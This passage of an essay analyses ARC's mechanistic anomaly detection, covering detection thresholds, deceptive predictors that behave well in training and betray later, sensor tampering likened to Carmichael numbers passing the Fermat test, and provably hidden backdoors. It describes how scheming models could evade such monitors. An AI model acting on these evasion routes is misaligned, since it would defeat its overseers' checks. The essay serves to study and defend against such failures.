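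The other remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution over plans that more closely matches the normal mix of reasons. In the five-reason example with ε = 0.05, a large batch of plans with the same mix as D passes, because the worst plausibly good set explains 95% of the batch even though it leaves out the trap and the tampering. If half the plans relied on tampering, that set would explain at most half the batch. But if the AI replaced every trap plan with a tampering plan, the worst set would still explain 95%, so a batch can pass with tampering in one plan out of twenty, which would be far too many if a single theft were a catastrophe.

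Xu told Filan that if people have a million clean samples, the model can't be doing something terrible much more often than once in a million, or they would have seen it. (If the rate were three in a million, a million independent samples would include no case of it only about 5% of the time.) By the same reasoning, he expected a detector that flags every mechanism absent from those samples to have a false positive rate of around one in a million.

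That estimate holds for any one harmless mechanism, but the false alarms from many rare mechanisms add up. With a billion equally likely types of object permanence, a million samples could reveal at most a million types, so the next input would involve an unseen type at least 99.9% of the time. Xu's procedure is to inspect each flagged input, whitelist any harmless mechanisms and continue. This is practical if there are few rare mechanisms, but nobody could inspect hundreds of millions of them.

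### Terms of a sum

The billion types show that whether an explanation can leave out a mechanism depends on what counts as one mechanism. Dividing a common reason finely enough makes each piece small enough to leave out. In the extreme case, each input would be its own piece.

Christiano therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, with each term either in or out for all inputs at once. Leaving out "the thief cannot open the door" removes that reason on every night when the door stopped a thief, which leaves a quarter of the behavior on D unexplained. When ε is small, no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave that much unexplained, so the rule never flags a night on which the locked door kept a thief out as usual.

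Suppose sub-explanations could also pick out single inputs, as a classifier can if it is free to label each case good or bad. Then for any x*, one sub-explanation would be all of Π plus "except on x*". It would explain practically everything on D and nothing about x*. The minimum would be 0 for every input, so the rule would flag every input, honest or not.

Christiano describes the problem the other way round. He writes that if cherry-picking were allowed, people could always find a plausibly good reason that *explains* any given instance. That is true but harmless under his rule, which depends on the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the least. It would matter under a rule that cleared an input whenever a single plausibly good sub-explanation explained it, but that rule would be useless even without cherry-picking, because the full Π always counts as plausibly good and, if it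 includes tampering, explains tampered inputs too.

His summary for Steiner contains a similar reversal. It describes searching for a sub-explanation that covers almost all of D but not the new input, and calling the input potentially anomalous if the search fails. Under the rule, the input is potentially anomalous if the search succeeds. Christiano gives the correct direction in his reply to Ramana Kumar in the same ARC discussion, where he says it is fine if some explanations cover both the training data and the new input, as long as others cover the training data but not the new input.

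Nobody has defined the permitted sub-explanations precisely enough to prove that they avoid cherry-picking. However, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about a related problem, detecting backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a trigger input. The paper describes a game in which an attacker picks a distribution and a function that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker may replace the function with another from the same class that gives a different output on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

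With unlimited computing power, the defender can become almost certain of winning exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of points on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. In the hard case, the distribution is spread evenly over such a set, and the trigger is the only point in the set where the attacker changes the function. The outputs on the other points then give no information about the correct output on the trigger. The theorem concerns functions and does not directly apply to sub-explanations, but the difficulty is similar, because the more freely someone can change one case without affecting the rest, the less the rest can reveal about it.

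### How clean the data must be

The rule depends on ε being larger than the true share of bad causes on D. People can't find that share by counting bad cases, because successful tampering looks like a safe diamond. Christiano justifies a small ε by saying that people may be able to prepare the training set carefully. If their guess for ε is too low, the rule can fail completely. Suppose ε is 0.001, but tampering accounts for 0.002 of the behavior on D. A set that leaves out tampering would explain only 0.998 of the behavior, so every plausibly good set has to include it, and every tampered input passes.

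Later work also relies on clean data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* measures how strongly the model's behavior on a new input is linked to its behavior on each trusted sample. For image classifiers, it averages the scores within each class of trusted images and keeps the highest average. This is sensible if every trusted sample is clean, because a strong link to any class then suggests that the input is safe. But if an attacker's images made up much of one class, a strong link to that class could make the attacker's next image look safe too. Christiano's rule takes the worst case to tolerate some contamination, but only up to ε.

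Xu asked in the interview how anyone would know that the clean set is clean, and said he didn't quite know. His tentative answer starts from a model with random weights, whose actions are too incoherent to hack all the sensors. If the camera shows a diamond under that model, it does so because there is one. People could then ask whether a diamond appears for the same reason under the trained model. But a random model also can't mount a clever defense, so this comparison could certify only reasons that require no skill.

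*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC employee, is more pessimistic, concluding that a training set probably can't be both diverse enough and free of misaligned behavior. In terms of the rule, a more varied D is likely to split the honest behavior among more reasons, making each one rarer, and to give the model more opportunities to misbehave unseen. Fewer values of ε would then be large enough to exclude the bad causes but small enough to keep the good ones.

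## When the policy was already deceptive during training

The ε rule is for finding bad causes that are rare on D. But a deceptive goal may influence the policy's behavior on every input. In that case, the argument's fourth premise, that deception is a cause absent from D, is false.

In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when a deceptive model stops cooperating. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the approach to sensor tampering may also apply directly to treacherous turns.

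### The predictor that wants paperclips

In 2022 ARC illustrated this hope with a neural network trained to predict videos. The network ends up with the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips in the world, and it gives whatever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. On D, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it has to do so to survive. After deployment, it decides that deliberately wrong predictions would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips.

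Christiano's hope is that different mechanisms explain the variation in the two sets of answers, even though the same parts of the network produce both. A simple formula makes this easier to see. Let h be 1 if the predictor decides to be honest and 0 if it decides not to be. Let b be what it believes the camera will show, and let s be the answer that best serves its plans. Its output is then

h·b + (1 − h)·s.

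On D, h is always 1, so the second term disappears and the output equals b. Any difference between two predictions there comes from a difference in the predictor's beliefs. When the predictor lies, h is 0, and the output equals s regardless of what it believes.

The predictor outputs 1 if it predicts that the camera will show the diamond, and 0 if it predicts an empty pedestal. Suppose the correct answer is 1 in nine out of ten cases in D and the predictor gets every case right, so its average output is 0.9. An explanation at this level amounts to "the predictor is honest, so its output is b". On a new input, the predictor expects the robots to take the diamond, so b is 0, but it answers 1 so that nobody interferes.

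| Case | h | b | s | Output | Estimate from "output = b" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 1 | 1 | not used | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Theft, honestly predicted | 1 | 0 | not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, with a lie about it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dishonest, but the truth suits its plans | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is the output minus the estimate. The lie is only 0.1 above the average output, so it doesn't look unusual. But the old explanation's estimate is 0, which is 0.9 below the average, so the gap is 1 and the explanation doesn't account for the lie. In the last row, the predictor has stopped being honest but happens to give the true answer, so a test of outputs alone misses the change.

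One could catch that case by checking h itself. Mark Xu proposed something similar when Filan described an AI that makes the same plan every time it acts, which is to behave well through day 49 and take over the world on day 50. It checks the date and does what the plan requires, so if training ends on day 40, nobody sees it misbehave.

Xu replied that any explanation of the good behavior has to account for the date check. People who examined this system would find that it was ready to kill everyone if the check came out differently, and they would want to know why it never did so in training. The reason is that the check always gives the same result during training, and the rest of the explanation depends on this lemma. On day 50 the lemma is false, and Xu would flag the input even if nobody could tell what the AI was about to do.

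### The same reason throughout

David Matolcsi, a former ARC employee, objects that a schemer that betrays people may be acting for its usual reason, which is to gain power in the long term. It would be nice during training and attack later because each was the most useful thing it could do for that goal at the time. The researcher Oliver Daniels has made the same objection.

The objection doesn't depend on any disagreement about what the network computes. One can also describe the paperclip predictor's output as

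the answer a that maximizes P(a, x),

where P(a, x) is the number of paperclips it expects if it gives answer a to input x. On D the best answer is b, and on the bad input it is s. This description fits the same weights as the formula with h, and it gives the same output on every input. In the formula with h, something inside the model changes when it turns on people. In this one, the rule stays the same and only the input changes.

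Filan reached the same problem by thinking about chess. Someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position, perhaps for the first time, so their reasoning is the same as before only if it is described very abstractly. Described that abstractly, the reasoning of an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also the same as before when the chance comes. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection" and restated it with a meteor heading for Earth. A good AI would do something unprecedented to deflect the meteor, while a deceptive one might notice that people were distracted and start a robot rebellion. Filan wasn't sure what notion of a reasoning mechanism would distinguish the two.

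When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he described a risk that fits the objection well. Models that seek reward while trying to avoid penalties for bad behavior might escape human control simply to cheat without a penalty. He thought no conceptually surprising change was needed to get from a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward to one that would try to take over the US government. He was discussing whether current safety methods will keep working, and did not apply the point to MAD. But if he is right, a full explanation of how the model earned its reward in training might already include the motive for a takeover.

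### Too narrow or too broad

People who use the test must decide how broadly to describe the model's behavior. If they describe it narrowly, they will flag any change in something that was constant on D. This catches the day-50 plan, but Xu admitted that it also flags too much. A model that had seen only earlier dates would be flagged in 2024 just because the year was new. Filan added that such a change can affect a lot of what a model does. His example was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose users insisted that the year was 2023 when nobody had said anything like that in training.

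A broad description avoids this false alarm, because a paperclip maximizer in 2024 is still choosing the answer that leads to the most paperclips. But it is also doing that when it joins the rebellion, so the rebellion wouldn't be flagged either.

Matolcsi concedes that some description in between might catch the betrayal without too many false alarms. He never really understood why ARC believes such a description has to exist, but he finds it hard to argue about specifics when so little is known about how the algorithm would work.

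False alarms matter less here than for ELK, which has to give correct answers in unfamiliar situations. ARC suggested that for deceptive models it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people oversee it, which is a reason to prefer a narrow description. This approach still requires people to have time to check each flag and to be able to recognize a betrayal.

### What could settle the level

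The definition of G doesn't fix the level, because G uses only the arguments in Π. If Π contains the predictor's search for the answer with the most paperclips, G can follow that search on x* and arrive at the lie, but it can't if Π contains only "the output is b". So whoever supplies Π chooses the level, unless another part of the test restricts them.

The first step of the test does restrict explanations, because Π has to give a reason for the low loss on D. "The predictor gives the answer that leads to the most paperclips" doesn't explain the low loss by itself, since it doesn't connect paperclips with accuracy. Π also needs the fact that on D accurate answers lead to the most paperclips. On the bad input the motive is the same, but accurate answers no longer lead to the most paperclips, so even the broad explanation gives no reason to expect an accurate answer. This is a serious reply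 to the "same reason" objection, and Xu's point about the date check is an instance of it.

The reply fails when the link also holds on the bad input x*. Suppose the loss comes from a network that imitates human ratings, and the predictor needs good ratings to survive. Then the explanation Π can account for the low loss by showing that the predictor works out which answer people will rate highly and gives it. G should expect a low loss on both D and x*, even though the answer is true on D and a convincing lie on x*. The explanation is legitimate because it correctly describes how the predictor chose its answers all along.

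Another option is to prefer the shortest explanation. Surprise accounting penalizes Π for each computation, so showing once that the predictor is honest throughout D might incur a smaller penalty than following its planning on every input. That would favor the narrow description. But if one compact planning routine controls everything the network does, the broad description could be shorter. The length of an explanation has no obvious connection to whether a change in behavior is dangerous.

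The search for the worst sub-explanation looks more promising, since it can work even when Π contains the whole scheme. People could keep the mechanism that leads from "no chance to rebel" to an honest answer and leave out the one that leads from "a chance to rebel" to a lie. The remaining mechanism would explain all the behavior on D but not the betrayal, so the rule would flag the betrayal. This works only if the two mechanisms are separate, as they are in h·b + (1 − h)·s, where each has its own term. "The answer that maximizes P(a, x)" has just one term, and leaving it out would also remove the explanation of D. People therefore have to decide what counts as one mechanism before applying the rule, which is the original problem.

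Xu suggested leaving the policy's motives out of the explanation. He would give the policy's proposed action to a model that predicts its consequences, and ask whether the diamond appears in the prediction for the normal reason. It then makes no difference whether the policy wants to protect diamonds or make paperclips. Filan asked whether "the AI wanted X, therefore X" might still count as an explanation when the AI is good at getting what it wants. Xu found this compelling in a sense, and confusing, but thought mechanisms had to be more detailed. Wanting a diamond to appear doesn't guarantee that a particular action will make one appear, so an explanation has to include what the action does to each sensor.

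This proposal assumes that the predictor is honest, which Xu considered unrealistic in a variety of cases. In Christiano's example, the predictor itself is deceptive. It is also hard in practice to find the boundary between planning and prediction inside one trained network. When Filan asked about this, Xu said he didn't find this particular hope especially plausible.

Each of these ideas would rule out some descriptions, but none determines which one is right. Without a rule for choosing the level of description, two people could apply the test to the same betrayal and get opposite results.

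### Small betrayals during training

So far, h has been 1 on every input in D. Matolcsi points out that a deceptive model might already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion during training, so its final betrayal would not be completely unprecedented.

For example, suppose D contains 10,000 inputs, and the predictor slants its answer on 20 of them without anyone noticing. Then h is 0 on 0.2% of D. A complete Π has to include the predictor's decision to lie and its way of choosing lies, because both contribute to the behavior that Π explains. Π may therefore already cover a much bigger lie that the predictor tells after deployment. The ε rule could still exclude the lies if ε were above 0.002, but people who hadn't noticed any of the 20 would have little reason to set it that high.

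Slanting a forecast and helping a robot rebellion may well be different mechanisms under a narrow description, but under a broader one, both are cases of lying when it is safe and useful to lie. The small lies therefore make it matter even more how broadly we describe the mechanism.

### Lies that look good and open attacks

The paperclip predictor succeeds only if people believe its lie, but some betrayals don't have to be hidden. Matolcsi gives the example of a diamond theft that would itself be a catastrophe. A model that detects that people are no longer watching constantly could steal the diamond and let the camera show an empty vault.

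The low-loss test addresses the disguised betrayal because it starts from an output that looks good. In the forum discussion of ARC's 2022 post, Christiano gave the example of a model that answers questions coherently. On D, its answers are coherent because the facts are consistent with each other. When the model is deceiving people, it keeps its answers consistent to avoid looking incoherent. The answers are equally coherent in both cases, so the difference would have to show up in the explanation.

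An open attack doesn't meet the test's first condition for x*, that the actual loss is low. If people can calculate the loss before the action takes effect, they can reject the action without any explanation of the model. Often they can't, because the loss depends on something they don't have yet. The true loss of a video prediction, for example, depends on the video, which nobody has until the events are over. Even the paperclip predictor's lie has a high true loss, but people find out too late. The test applies to the lie only if the loss measures how good the prediction looks when people receive it.

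One could drop this condition and flag any input for which Π no longer predicts a low loss. That could give a warning before an open attack, since it wouldn't require knowing how the action turned out. But it would also flag honest mistakes and harmless inputs that Π doesn't cover, which would worsen the problem with narrow descriptions.

A flag is also useful only if people can act on it. One participant in a forum discussion of the proposal worried that retraining a model on flagged inputs would select for models that don't set off the detector. Christiano replied that people could use a slow, trusted process, such as a very extensive human evaluation, to judge each flagged case and add it to the training data. If the model learned quickly, it would stop attempting treacherous turns after a few such cases. That is plausible if training changes the model's goal. A predictor whose goal was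 still to make paperclips might learn only to avoid lying in that particular situation.

### An honest predictor that suspects a simulation

ARC also describes a predictor that goes wrong without intending to deceive. It honestly predicts the world but thinks it may be in a simulation. It reasons about who might have built the simulation and concludes that the most likely purpose is to influence predictors like itself. Its predictions are reasonable in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it thinks the simulators are fairly likely to introduce errors to change its behavior, so it predicts those errors.

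According to ARC, this should be a mechanistic anomaly for the same reasons as the deceptive case, but that is true only with a more detailed description. This predictor is always honest, so h is 1 and its output is b even when the prediction is disastrous. The explanation that exposed the paperclip predictor's lie, "the output is b", would also fully account for this failure, so it would not flag it as an anomaly.

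To catch it, people would have to look inside the belief. As a simplified example, let w be the predictor's forecast for the ordinary world, e the forecast if simulators interfere, and q the probability it gives to interference. Then

b = (1 − q)·w + q·e.

On D, q is close to 0 and w accounts for nearly all the variation. At the key moment, q is large and e drives the output. This has the same form as the liar's formula, but one level down. Someone who chose a description to catch lies could miss it.

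### Predicting the betrayal in advance

MAD can flag a problem only once a suspicious input arrives. Christiano's 2026 account of ARC's work describes another use for explanations that could reveal the problem earlier. If people understand mechanistically why a model predicts well on the training set, they can predict when different inputs will make it less accurate. His example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes people are training it.

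Suppose the paperclip predictor has an average loss of 0.01 when it is honest and 1 when it lies, and it believes that training is over on one in a million inputs from D. Its average loss on D is then about 0.010001. If people tested it on 1,000 random inputs, they would see no lie about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that after deployment it believes training is over on 90% of inputs. An explanation that includes the condition for honesty gives an expected loss of

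0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.901.

People could do this calculation without having seen a lie. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) uses the similar example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such failures can be too rare to find by random sampling and then become much more likely when the inputs change. Hilton, who works at ARC, argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for this problem than treating the model as a black box.

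In the plan Winer outlined for ARC, researchers would estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior from what they know about the model's internal algorithm, without needing even one sample of the behavior. They would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The estimator would have to stay accurate throughout this training, because otherwise training could lower the estimate without lowering the actual probability.

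The calculation differs from MAD in what it asks G to estimate. MAD uses G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π) to find out whether the old explanation covers one particular output. Here the quantity is

G(average of L(x, M(x)) over D′ | Π),

where D′ is the distribution of inputs that people expect after deployment. A high value is a warning about the model as a whole, and they can act on it before they deploy anything.

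Calculating how much harm to expect avoids part of the dilemma, because nobody has to decide whether the honesty and the lies have the same reason. The broad description even helps, since people could combine "it gives the answer that leads to the most paperclips" with some facts about the world after deployment and work out that the predictor will lie. If a model did something new in 2027 but did it just as well, its predicted loss would stay low, and there would be no false alarm.

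The difficulty returns when people decide what to include in Π. To explain the low loss on D, Π may only need to show that the predictor detects no sign of deployment there and is therefore honest. People can then see that its honesty depends on a condition, but not what it does when the condition fails. If they assume it would lie, they will get a warning about every condition that happened to hold throughout D, including the year. To distinguish the dangerous conditions from the harmless ones, they need Π to cover the lies as well, but then MAD may no longer flag those lies.

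Prediction also works only if the loss measures the harm. If people measure loss by ratings and the predictor's lies will get good ratings, the predicted loss after deployment is low. The method is therefore better suited to open attacks, and to lies that some later measurement would expose, than to the permanent deceptions MAD was meant to catch.

Predicting a betrayal from the explanation is probably also harder than recognizing one when it happens. In 2022, ARC distinguished between recognizing an attack given the attacking input and finding a hidden backdoor in a model "at rest", without seeing the attack. It expected recognition to be "radically easier". Predicting a betrayal is closer to examining a model at rest, and it depends on having a very good explanation. ARC is betting that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training a network to do it. Christiano thinks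 this bet is more likely to fail than succeed, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

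## Whether an efficient test can tell two mechanisms apart

Even if honest behavior and betrayal count as two different causes, someone still has to work out which of them produced a given output, in a reasonable amount of time. This took no effort in the toy vault circuit, because "no theft attempted" was one of the inputs. A real network may depend on such a fact without containing it in a form people can read. Christiano's hardest case, in the Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms, comes from arithmetic.

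### A test that primes and impostors both pass

The Fermat test is a way to check whether a whole number n is prime. It divides a^n by n, where a is a random number smaller than n, and n passes if the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every choice of a. The calculation is fast because a computer can find a^n by repeated squaring, which takes about a thousand squarings when n has 300 digits.

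Most composite numbers fail. For example, 341 (11 · 31) passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3. A few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which the textbook chapter *Primes — Probably* notes passes for every prime base. *Probability a number is prime* (2010) says Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing large numbers is extraordinarily unlikely to meet one by accident. Below 1,000 there are 168 primes and one Carmichael number.

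The reason 561 passes starts from a fact about primes. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. So does a raised to any multiple of p − 1. Now 561 = 3 · 11 · 17, and subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560:

560 = 2 · 280 = 10 · 56 = 16 · 35.

So a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and multiplying by a shows that a^561 and a leave the same remainder for each prime. (If one of these primes divides a, both remainders are 0.) Because 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, a^561 and a also leave the same remainder when divided by 561, so 561 passes the test.

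Christiano gives the general condition as "for all primes p dividing n, p − 1 divides n − 1". The condition also requires that no prime divide n twice. Otherwise 9 would qualify, since its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8, but 2^9 = 512 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 9. A prime n meets the condition trivially because its only prime factor is n itself, while a Carmichael number meets it through a series of coincidences.

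In the analogy, passing the test represents a smiling face on the camera, being prime represents a happy person in front of it, and being a Carmichael number represents tampering. People run the test on random numbers, notice how often they pass, and explain the rate by saying that many numbers are prime and primes always pass. Christiano knew of no way to estimate the passing rate without first estimating how common primes are, so primality seems to be an essential step in the explanation. To apply MAD to a new number that passes, someone has to check whether it is prime, which they could not do if the Fermat test were the only test anyone had.

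The rarity of Carmichael numbers no longer protects the test once someone searches for a number with an additional property. Suppose they want a multiple of 3, larger than 3, that passes for every a. No prime qualifies, so the search can only find Carmichael numbers, the first of which is 561. A planner that searches for actions with good-looking results could have the same problem. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC expects that if keeping people safe becomes steadily harder, actions that tamper with the sensors will eventually outnumber actions that keep people safe.

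One commenter on the Alignment Forum thought this was a problem of capability rather than alignment. An AI that had never encountered a Carmichael number would lack the data to recognize one, they argued, and more training could fix that. Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to recognize a Carmichael number to exploit one. It can run the Fermat test on any candidate and correctly predict whether it will pass, so it can search until it finds one that does. He agreed that the situation would be extremely weird, since in some sense such a predictor "doesn't know" whether the people it predicts are really there. He still wanted to rule it out, because a competent AI could disempower humanity this way whether or not anyone called it an alignment failure.

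### The number that gives 561 away

People can in fact tell primes from Carmichael numbers, using the Rabin-Miller test. If n is an odd prime, only two remainders on division by n give 1 when squared, namely 1 and n − 1, which behaves like −1. There are more such remainders when n has several different odd prime factors. So once a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1, the test halves the exponent to check whether the number that gave 1 when squared is 1 or n − 1. It keeps halving as long as the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even.

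For 561 the exponent 560 can be halved four times, down to 35. With a = 2 the remainders are:

| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2^35 | 263 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^280 | 1 |
| 2^560 | 1 |

Each number in the right-hand column is the remainder when the square of the number above it is divided by 561. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 · 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, which is −1, so 561 is not prime. The extra root exists because 561 = 3 · 11 · 17, and 67 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3 and by 11 but 16, or −1, on division by 17. For the prime 13, 2^3, 2^6 and 2^12 leave remainders 8, 12 and 1, and the square root of 1 that appears is 12, which is −1 modulo 13.

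A second test, a randomized version of the AKS test, replaces the number a with the expression a + X. If n is prime, every middle term in the expansion of (a + X)^n is a multiple of n, so only a^n + X^n remains when each term is reduced to its remainder on division by n. For n = 3, (1 + X)^3 = 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the two middle terms leave no remainder on division by 3. For n = 4, the expansion contains 6X², which does leave a remainder on division by 4. Writing out every term would take too long for a large n, so the test sets X^r equal to 1 for some small r. This keeps the expression short and still detects most composites.

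Both tests resemble the Fermat test, but Christiano knew of no automatic way to derive either from it. People had the Fermat test for many years before they found a robust one, which he dates to the 1970s. A general procedure for separating mechanisms would have to rediscover a robust test without using any facts about numbers.

Watching the computation might not be enough either. A standard way to calculate 2^561 by repeated squaring goes through 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280, so the 67 that reveals 561 to be composite appears among the intermediate results of the ordinary Fermat test. Someone with a complete record of the calculation would have this evidence, but without the theory of square roots they would have no reason to notice it. People with complete access to a network's activations could likewise have the evidence they need and lack the theory to recognize it.

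### A discriminator that exists and one that people can build

In the forum discussion, a commenter named Benton pointed out two meanings of "distinguishable". The first is that, for a given model, there exists an efficient algorithm, called a discriminator, that identifies the mechanism at work on any input. The second is that there is an efficient procedure for producing the discriminator for any model. With the Fermat test, the discriminator exists, but nobody has the procedure. Benton thought that safety work needs the procedure, because a discriminator can exist without anyone knowing how to find it. He doubted that discriminators exist for every pair of mechanisms, but was inclined to think that one exists for sensor tampering, which may have special features that people could exploit.

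Christiano thought a procedure that works for every model was too much to hope for, because a model could be a scrambled program. For example, the circuit "A or B", which outputs 1 if either part does, can be scrambled so that nobody can see the two parts. A simple discriminator would unscramble the circuit and check A and B separately, but finding it from the scrambled circuit alone may be infeasible. However, scrambling the circuit requires a secret key, so a training process that can find the scrambled circuit should also be able to find the key. He therefore wanted a weaker result, in which the procedure also receives a hint, such as the key, that is no harder to learn than the model.

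For the Fermat test, a suitable hint might point to certain parts of the calculation with the instruction "randomize these". Christiano had no such hint, but thought one plausible for the AKS test in particular. This kind of hint does work in another of his examples, the determinant of a matrix. In a two-by-two matrix the determinant is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, and it can be 0 for two reasons:

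- with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), it is 1 · 4 − 2 · 2, and the two products cancel;
- with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), both products contain a zero, so there is nothing to cancel.

We can tell which reason applies by replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers and recalculating the determinant. The first matrix might become (3, 5) and (1, 2), with determinant 1, while the second will always have determinant 0. This also works for large matrices, which have far too many products to list. Here the discriminator is the original function run on partly randomized inputs, so specifying it takes hardly any extra information.

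Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test could tell apart. He treated this as weak evidence that all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable, because a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough for outsiders to look for counterexamples. At the time, he guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He would have become noticeably more optimistic if someone had solved the primality case.

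He also considered a possible solution, which is to find a precise sense in which primes and Carmichael numbers are not distinct mechanisms. The condition that p − 1 divides n − 1 covers both. But people who accepted it as the explanation would have to classify 561 as normal, even though they wanted a prime. This solution therefore helps only if tampering still counts as a distinct mechanism when being a Carmichael number does not.

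### If the mechanisms cannot be separated

If no efficient discriminator exists, the problem affects ELK and interpretability as well as disabling MAD. The original ELK proposals look for a way of training that rewards a model for honest answers, but training could not find such a discriminator, however strongly it rewarded honesty. Interpretability has the same problem because people could understand the network in some sense and still have no practical way to tell whether a particular plan looks good because of tampering.

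In debate, another proposed safety method, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. If the best way to plan uses an opaque predictor whose mechanisms nobody can separate, the debaters can't separate them either. Christiano's one consolation was that debate might then produce weaker systems rather than systems that tamper. He added that a large enough disadvantage could itself be catastrophic, presumably because developers who didn't use debate would get ahead unless everyone coordinated.

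He outlined three fallbacks:

- **Make tampering harder than the real task.** People could deploy many redundant sensors, have AI systems look for weaknesses in them, and treat anything odd in the record as suspicious. But Christiano found it frightening to depend on the balance of physical power in a world where the most capable systems all "want" to tamper.
- **Make accidental tampering impossible.** Any successful tampering would then have to be deliberate, and the part of the system that proposes actions might reveal this even if the predictor does not. The gap is that a proposer might also find successful plans without distinguishing between the mechanisms.
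- **Check that the model knows what is going on.** "Is prime" is a bare fact with little internal structure, whereas a person in a room has a body, a position and a history. A model with a detailed mechanical understanding of people may never be in the position of the Fermat test.

The last of these also identifies the analogy's weakest point. The Fermat test can pass 561 because the test doesn't use the number's factors. But a predictor that forecasts a successful theft in detail presumably has to represent the thief, and a discriminator could find that representation.

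### A game with provable answers

In their 2024 backdoor paper, Christiano and colleagues turn part of the detection problem into a game about which they can prove results. An attacker changes a function f into f*, which must give a different output on a randomly chosen trigger input, x*, but can differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender then receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, and has to decide which. The attacker knows the defender's method and chooses f before x* is drawn, but builds f* afterwards.

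The defender sees a complete description of the function and can collect examples of its outputs, but never sees the other function for comparison. As in MAD, the defender must judge whether the function is behaving normally on a specific input.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original, and no defender could do better than random guessing. The trigger must also be chosen after f. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could build f with a single odd output at x*, then make f* by moving the odd output to another random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function whose one odd output is almost certainly not at the given input, and could not tell which function it was.

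With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by training a fresh model on outputs of the received function, using it to predict the output on the given input, and repeating this several times. If most predictions differ from the received function's actual output, the defender calls the input a trigger. Suppose ε is one in a million and the class of functions has a VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, of 1,000. Each fresh model can then learn from about 200,000 examples. The chance that these include an altered input is at most about 20%, and the majority vote makes up for the models that this misleads. By the bound in the proof, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time with enough repetitions.

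A defender with limited time can still use this method for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from examples. Defense can also be easier than learning. The paper's clearest case is the decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and outputs the answer at the end of the path. If inputs are uniformly random, one in 2^k follows a given path of k questions. If the trigger follows a path of k questions in the original tree and one of l questions in the altered tree, the two trees give different outputs on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 1/2^(k+l) of all inputs. At least one of the paths must therefore be long for the trees to differ on less than a fraction ε of inputs.

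The defender therefore only has to count the questions. If ε is 1/2^40, one of the paths has at least 20. In an original tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs take a path that long, so the defender can reject every input that does and will almost always be right. This takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it examines how the function arrived at an output instead of comparing that output with outputs on other inputs. This defense is probably the closest to a proven case of MAD, though in a very simple kind of model.

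A similar idea, flagging any input that produces a rare pattern at some gate, fails for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor at a single input in which every pattern occurs at every gate at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula without changing its function exposes the backdoor, because the new version contains a part that is true for only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs, or about one in 540 million for n = 30 variables. So whether a mechanism looks anomalous can depend on how the computation is written, and a defender may have to rewrite it before looking for anomalies.

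For general circuits of reasonable size, the paper proves that no efficient defense exists if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker changes the output only at the trigger, x*, and scrambles the circuit so that an efficient defender can hardly do better than guess. This result is compatible with the claim that a discriminator always exists, because checking whether the input is x* would be a perfect one, and the attacker can do that. But people cannot always construct a discriminator from the finished circuit, a possibility that Benton's distinction allows. Training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. ARC wants to follow training as it happens because deliberately scrambled programs could hide their structure from anyone who sees only the finished code.

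The positive results only partly carry over to deceptive models. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that a small ε is a reasonable assumption, since training would remove misbehavior that occurred often. But a deceptive model works out from clues when to defect, rather than having its trigger drawn at random. Training fresh models is also a doubtful defense if training produced the deception, because the fresh models might become deceptive in the same way. Mechanistic defenses avoid this second problem, which is why the 2024 paper ends with a call for more examples of them.

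### Finding the explanation in the first place

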